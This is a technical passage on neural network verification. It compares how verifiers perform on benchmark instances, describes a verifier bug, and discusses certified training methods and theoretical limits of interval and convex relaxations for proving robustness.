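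The largest instances have 128 pairs, so each of the 14 instances has a phase tree with at most 128 leaves. Yet Marabou proved only two instances, and NeuralSAT proved six. Part of the difficulty may be numerical, since γ is as small as 10^−5 in some instances. PyRAT proved all 14 in an average of 21 seconds, perhaps because its zonotopes preserve the relationship between z_1 and z_2.

The second construction is closer to the paired network. Two convolution channels compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c) from the same quantity s, with b > c. The correct class scores a constant Γ plus the average of the differences

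ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

over all pairs and all positions in the image. No difference is ever negative, but the errors of single-neuron relaxations add up across pairs.

Suppose each s is an independent input between −1 and 1, with b = 0.005, c = −0.005 and Γ = 0.001. A convex cell that contains two different corners of the input cube again allows a violation at their midpoint, so with 40 pairs, a cover without cuts needs at least 2^40 cells, about a trillion. With cuts, each pair needs only two small leaves. In one leaf, the neuron with input s + c is inactive, so its output is 0 and the difference cannot be negative. In the other, it is active and its output is s + c, which is less than s + b and therefore less than the other neuron's output.

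In the tested networks, the pairs share pixels, so this lower bound does not apply directly. The five tools each solved between 31 and 36 of the 46 instances. Their methods differ widely, so the similar counts may point to a shared weakness, such as relaxing the two neurons of a pair separately. But the counts do not show whether the tools failed on the same instances.

### Wrong answers and a bug

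Troxell and colleagues knew the correct answers in advance, so they could recognise mistakes. Marabou reported five violations that do not exist, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for example when the region extended to 99.9% of the exact safe radius.

Tests on networks built to be unsafe revealed the more serious bug. Robustness can often be violated in any of several ways, such as when any one of nine wrong classes gets a higher score than the correct one. The property holds only if every one of these alternatives is impossible. When one open-source verifier passed the alternatives to its integer programming solver, it returned the answer for the last one it had checked. If the third alternative was possible and the ninth was not, it could report that the network was safe. The developers have since corrected the error.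 A certificate would have exposed it, because a checker would have required a refutation of each alternative, and an alternative that is possible cannot be refuted.

### Measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues also describe each instance by a difficulty profile of five numbers, which they estimate without running a verifier:

- the smallest safety margin among sampled inputs
- the gap between this margin and the bound from interval arithmetic, relative to the margin
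- the share of unstable neurons
- the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients among the samples
- the number of inputs over which the gradient is spread

The profile can suggest why a tool fails. On the older benchmark MNIST_fc, the last 16 instances have a relative gap of at least 200,000, far above the others. On oval21, seven instances that at most two tools could prove have gradients spread over more than 1,000 inputs. No single number is enough to explain the failures, however. For example, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the gradient depended on few inputs.

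However, networks with the same profile can need certificates of very different sizes. In the paired network, the margin is 1/2 everywhere, the relative gap is 4n, two thirds of the neurons are unstable, and the gradient is always zero. The variant described earlier, in which all n pairs read the same input x, has the same five numbers if each pair receives x through its own neuron. But with updated bounds, the variant needs only two leaves, while the paired network needs at least 2^n. The profile measures how loose a relaxation is, but not whether a single split can fix many neurons at once.

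### From running time to certificate size

A verifier's running time limits the size of its certificate, but on a GPU this limit can be very loose. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN without clipping processed about 1.2 million subproblems per second on lsnc and about 2,800 per second on nn4sys. The certificate for a ten-second run could therefore have about six million leaves on lsnc and 14,000 on nn4sys.

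More time does not necessarily mean a longer certificate either. On nn4sys, as described earlier, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems but took longer. Wizwand's results page, *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, also lists relaxed clipping, which proved the same number of properties. Relaxed clipping processed 2,691,750 subproblems, about 26% more than complete clipping, but took 1,193.89 seconds, less than half the time. Adding a reordering step reduced these figures to 2,300,894 subproblems and 1,166.08 seconds.

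Comparisons between tools are even less reliable. All five verifiers verified all 50 networks with contracting layers, but nnenum averaged 2.0 seconds and NeuralSAT averaged 232.4 seconds. The tools also differ greatly in which queries take them longer, as their times in seconds on three safe ACAS Xu instances from the 2025 competition show.

| Instance | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum |
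|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.76 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 1.48 |
| 35 | 8.66 | 20.4 | 76.1 | 19.9 | 3.26 |
| 17 | 8.35 | 19.5 | 58.4 | 17.5 | 62.3 |

PyRAT took seven times as long on instance 35 as on instance 7, but α,β-CROWN took only 12% longer. Six of α,β-CROWN's eight seconds are start-up time, while nnenum starts in less than one second. Every tool except nnenum solved instance 17 faster than instance 35; nnenum took 19 times as long on instance 17. It also took 61.5 seconds on another instance, so it may switch methods after a minute. If so, the delay has little to do with the length of the proof.

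A timeout is the weakest evidence of certificate size, because Marabou ran out of time on most of the networks with opposed pairs even though their trees have at most 128 leaves.

Competitions could collect better data by asking for certificates. The SAT Competition already requires proofs of unsatisfiability in its main track. VNN-COMP awards the same ten points for a safe answer with or without a proof, although Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Under such a rule, SobolBox would lose its points for all safe answers, and NNV for those that rest on statistics. The organisers would also have to decide how much time and disk space a certificate may take, and the results would then include its size.

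## Choosing the network so that a short certificate exists

The comparisons so far varied the proof system for a fixed network, but one can also keep the verifier fixed and vary the network. De Palma (2026) did this in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, using two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same seven-layer architecture. One was trained only against attacks, and the other was also trained to be easy to certify. A branch-and-bound verifier had up to 600 seconds per image, and each pixel value could change by at most 2/255.

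| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The two networks withstand attacks about equally often, but the verifier proved over 50 times as many images safe for the second. Changing the proof system had a smaller effect on one of the networks that Salman and colleagues trained against attacks, raising the share of images proved safe from about 38% to 66%. So for image classifiers, training can matter more than the proof system. This evidence is limited because the second network computes a different and less accurate function, and because the percentages count proofs found within a time limit, which is only a rough guide to the length of the shortest proof.

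### Putting the bound into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For an image of class y, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ_i exp(f_i − f_y))

where f_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong ones. Adversarial training computes this loss at an input found by an attack. The result is a lower bound on the worst loss in the region, because a stronger attack might find a worse input. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. With interval bounds, each training step works as follows:

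1. Propagate the box around the image through the network.
2. For each wrong class i, compute a lower bound m_i on f_y − f_i.
3. Compute the loss log(1 + Σ_i exp(−m_i)).
4. Change the weights in the direction that reduces it.

If this loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the sum is below 1 and every m_i is positive. The interval calculation then proves that no wrong class can get the highest score. The checker can repeat the calculation, so the certificate is the empty string. Training produces such proofs for training images, but a verifier still has to check each new image.

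Early versions of interval bound propagation (IBP) made networks hard to train. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the original 2018 method had to enlarge the box gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. CROWN-IBP later used linear bounds for the output and intervals for the hidden layers, and better starting weights shortened the process.

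Surprisingly, training with interval bounds usually produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that the loss from tighter bounds can jump, or change too much, when the weights change slightly. In the earlier example −ReLU(x), with x between −1 and u, DeepPoly's upper bound jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as u exceeds 1, while the interval bound stays at 0.

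### Combining interval bounds with attacks

Pure interval training restricts the weights so much that accuracy suffers. Newer methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR propagates only a small box around an input found by an attack. MTL-IBP adds two losses,

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss)

with α between 0 and 1, and CC-IBP mixes the score differences before computing the loss. Two recent methods also use a teacher, a network trained only against attacks. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network imitates the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, it imitates the teacher's output probabilities.

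A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so a low value does not guarantee a one-pass certificate. Kaulen and colleagues collected results for one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. One-pass methods certified 51.35% of the images and branch-and-bound certified 63.24%, so about 12 images in every 100 needed splits. A network trained with intervals alone reached 53.21% with one-pass linear bounds, and an attack showed that no method could certify more than 57.50%. Splits could therefore certify at most about 4 more images in every 100, but the network's standard accuracy was only 67.35%, compared with 80.11% for the MTL-IBP network.

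The choices of network and proof system are therefore linked. A verifier that can split cases allows a more accurate network, because training no longer has to make every proof fit into one pass. This advantage almost disappears for input changes of up to 8/255, where splitting raised the share of inputs certified for an MTL-IBP network only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

Melis and colleagues varied α for AD-CERT between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little weight.

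### Training for stable neurons

Training can also directly reduce the number of unstable neurons, which cause the splits. A phase tree for k unstable neurons has at most 2^k leaves, so reducing k from 40 to 20 lowers this limit from about a trillion to about a million. The neurons may still change phase between images, as long as they rarely do so within the box around a single image. Xiao and colleagues developed a method that trains for this stability, which *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) lists among the early work on certifiable networks.

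IBP-R, an earlier method that De Palma also tested, trains adversarially with an added penalty on the area of the relaxations. For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation has area −lu/2. With u = 1, the area is 0.5 when l = −1 and 0.05 when l = −0.1. Reducing the area moves one of the bounds towards 0, which brings the neuron closer to stability. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R certified 60.84% of the images with a standard accuracy of 79.55%. CC-IBP did slightly better, with 63.51% and 79.83%.

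### The accuracy lost

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT networks with their teachers, which have the same architecture. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher. The teachers' certified accuracy is therefore probably low, but ten images are too few to estimate it precisely.

| Images and largest change | Standard accuracy, teacher → AD-CERT | AD-CERT correct under attack | AD-CERT certified |
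|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% → 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% → 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% → 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% → 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% → 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The last two columns differ by at most 3.3 points, so the verifier finds a proof for nearly every image on which the attack fails. The main problem for these networks is now that they misclassify too many images, with or without an attack, rather than that proofs are missing. The teachers are already less accurate than ordinarily trained networks, which exceed 95% on CIFAR-10.

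Older methods can do as well as a new one when they are carefully tuned. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings of four methods automatically. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP then certified 30.67% of the images with a standard accuracy of 39.75%. AD-CERT certified a smaller share at almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training certified 35.35%, only half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. The best result Baader and colleagues could cite for this task in 2019 was 32.04%, so progress at larger input changes has been slow.

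All these percentages may be somewhat too high. In their main comparison, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, which they note is common in this field. When they chose settings on separate images, the test results were worse.

A different architecture helps more at 8/255. SortNet, which does not use ReLU neurons, certified 40.39% with a standard accuracy of 54.84%. Its design ensures that no score changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. So if every pixel changes by at most ε, a lead of more than 2ε for the correct class proves robustness, and the checker only has to run the network once.

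### Every continuous function has a network that suits intervals

Baader and colleagues proved that interval-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, so if small errors are acceptable, the accuracy lost in training does not come from a limit on what these networks can compute. For any such function f and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives nearly exact results on every box in the domain. If the true minimum and maximum of f on a box are l and u, the computed interval contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ].

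The proof builds the network from small pieces:

1. Divide the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. For each slice, cover the places where f lies above it with boxes from a fine grid. For each box, build a small network, called a bump, that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 just outside it.
3. Add the bumps of each slice and clip the sum at 1, using 1 − ReLU(1 − z).
4. Multiply each clipped sum by δ/2, then add them all to the minimum of f.

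Clipping keeps the errors of overlapping bumps from adding up, so each slice contributes at most δ/2. On any given box, intervals lose precision only in the few slices near the true minimum and maximum.

Nested ReLUs do the same work in a smaller example. Consider the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

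For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. In the second network, the inner ReLU keeps the output from exceeding 1 and the outer ReLU keeps it from falling below 0.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it gives no way to train one and leaves open how large it must be. The network constructed in the proof can be enormous. For images with 784 pixels, even a grid with two cells along each axis contains 3^784 boxes, or about 10^374, and the construction may need a bump for each. An empty certificate is of little use if the checker must propagate intervals through a network that large.

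Converting an existing network into one that interval arithmetic can bound tightly is also hard in general. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites a proof that it is NP-hard. The network built from a Boolean formula with n variables has a maximum output of n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it is not. If a fast program could convert every such network into one that intervals bound to within 1/4, one could tell from the upper bound whether the formula is satisfiable, and P would equal NP.

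### Three points that intervals cannot handle

Mirman and colleagues also proved that for some tasks, no ReLU network can be verified with intervals. Their example uses three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2. The network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and interval analysis must prove that the sign stays the same within every distance below 1 of each point. No ReLU network of any size or shape meets these requirements.

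If one did, its output would be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside them, so it would be exactly 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a network has the same output at two points, the range that interval analysis computes for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. Here, the computed range for some interval [a, b] with −1 < a and b < 1 contains 0, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there, even though it is.

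The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, which has the right signs. For x between −ε and ε, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, which is positive only when ε is below 1/2. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs above by (x + ε)/2 and (ε − x)/2. These add up to ε, so the relaxation gives the exact lower bound 1 − ε. This slight change of proof system therefore proves every case with ε below 1, which intervals cannot do with any network.

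This limit is consistent with the existence theorem because a suitable network exists for each distance, even though no single network works for all of them. At a distance of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 0.01 away from 0 on all three intervals, so a network with δ = 0.005 is enough. As the distance approaches 1, that gap approaches 0, so δ must too.

Intervals have a stronger limit when the network has only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues considered points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with outputs that alternate between −1 and 1. They proved that once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, intervals cannot certify any such network as robust within a distance α of every point, even though a network with one hidden layer can be robust there. For α = 1/2, this happens at nine points.

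### Exact bounds under tighter relaxations

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* studies which continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces can be represented by at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. The table shows the results for functions of one input.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
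|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower line | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Joint relaxation of several neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more networks than DeepPoly is. Training with it would therefore offer a larger set of suitable networks, if the problems with discontinuous losses could be solved.

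With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even for the maximum of x and y, which is convex and never falls when an input rises. No finite ReLU network computes this function in a way that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly on every box. This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find, with the largest value at the box's upper corner and the smallest at its lower corner. Joint relaxations do not have this limit. Mao and colleagues proved that every piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that joint relaxations bound exactly. They also suggest using joint relaxations in training, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

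The existence theorem also covers the maximum, because it allows an error of δ. An error smaller than the safety margin does not prevent a proof of safety. So for any query with a positive margin, the theorems about exact bounds do not rule out a suitable network, but the network may have to grow as the margin shrinks.

### The same function in a different network

The paired network always outputs 0 on its input region, but a cover without cuts needs at least 2^n cells to prove that its output stays below 1/2. A network whose weights are all 0 computes the same function there, and intervals prove the same bound immediately. Certificate size therefore depends on how the network is written, even when the function is the same.

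The new network can have as many neurons as the old one. Multiplying all output weights and the output bias of the paired network by a positive number s leaves the output at 0 but changes the interval bound from 2n to 2ns. When s is below 1/(4n), interval bounds prove the property and the certificate is empty, although 2n neurons are still unstable. Interval training would push s down, since a smaller s reduces the bound without changing any output.

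The new network's certificate is enough if that network replaces the old one. Otherwise, the checker also needs a proof that the two networks agree on the input region. For the paired network, that proof is about as short as the certificate described earlier if cuts are allowed. Without cuts, it needs at least 2^n cells, because a proof that the output always equals 0 also proves that it stays below 1/2. The size of the proof therefore still depends on the proof system if the network is rewritten but the new version isn't deployed.

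If safety only requires an upper limit t on the output f, a designer can even guarantee it without examining the network. Replacing f with t − ReLU(t − f) clips the output at t, and interval arithmetic proves the limit immediately. But the clip applies to every input, while a safety property may cover only some of them. For example, the ACAS Xu property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500 applies only to distant, slow intruders, so clipping that score everywhere could change the network's advice in other situations. Robustness is even harder to build in this way, because the correct class differs from image to image.

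### Models that nobody can retrain

Many people who need a certificate cannot choose the network, and for a model already in use, the proof system is often the only thing they can choose. An outside auditor may receive only the weights, and a manufacturer may not want to change a model it has already tested and approved. Retraining would produce a new model that has lower accuracy and needs testing again. Certified training also requires the property to be specified in advance. The methods above train for robustness to small changes to each pixel, which does not ensure short certificates for other properties.

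Certified training has also not scaled far. De Palma's largest test used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of at most 1/255. CC-Dist reached a standard accuracy of 28.62% and certified 14.12% of the images, while a teacher with the same seven-layer architecture had a standard accuracy of 40.30%. CC-IBP, which has no teacher, reached a standard accuracy of 26.41% and certified 13.56%. De Palma did not test SABR, MTL-IBP or IBP-R on these images because of the computation required.

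Verification adds to this computing time, even for networks designed to be easy to certify. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks offered the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

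Networks that limit how fast their outputs can change, as SortNet does, have become much larger. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites LipNeXt, a method from the same year that extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. De Palma notes that such methods work best when the limit on changes to the input applies to their total Euclidean length rather than to each pixel. The certificates are short because the architecture guarantees how fast the outputs can change, so only someone who can still choose the architecture can get them.
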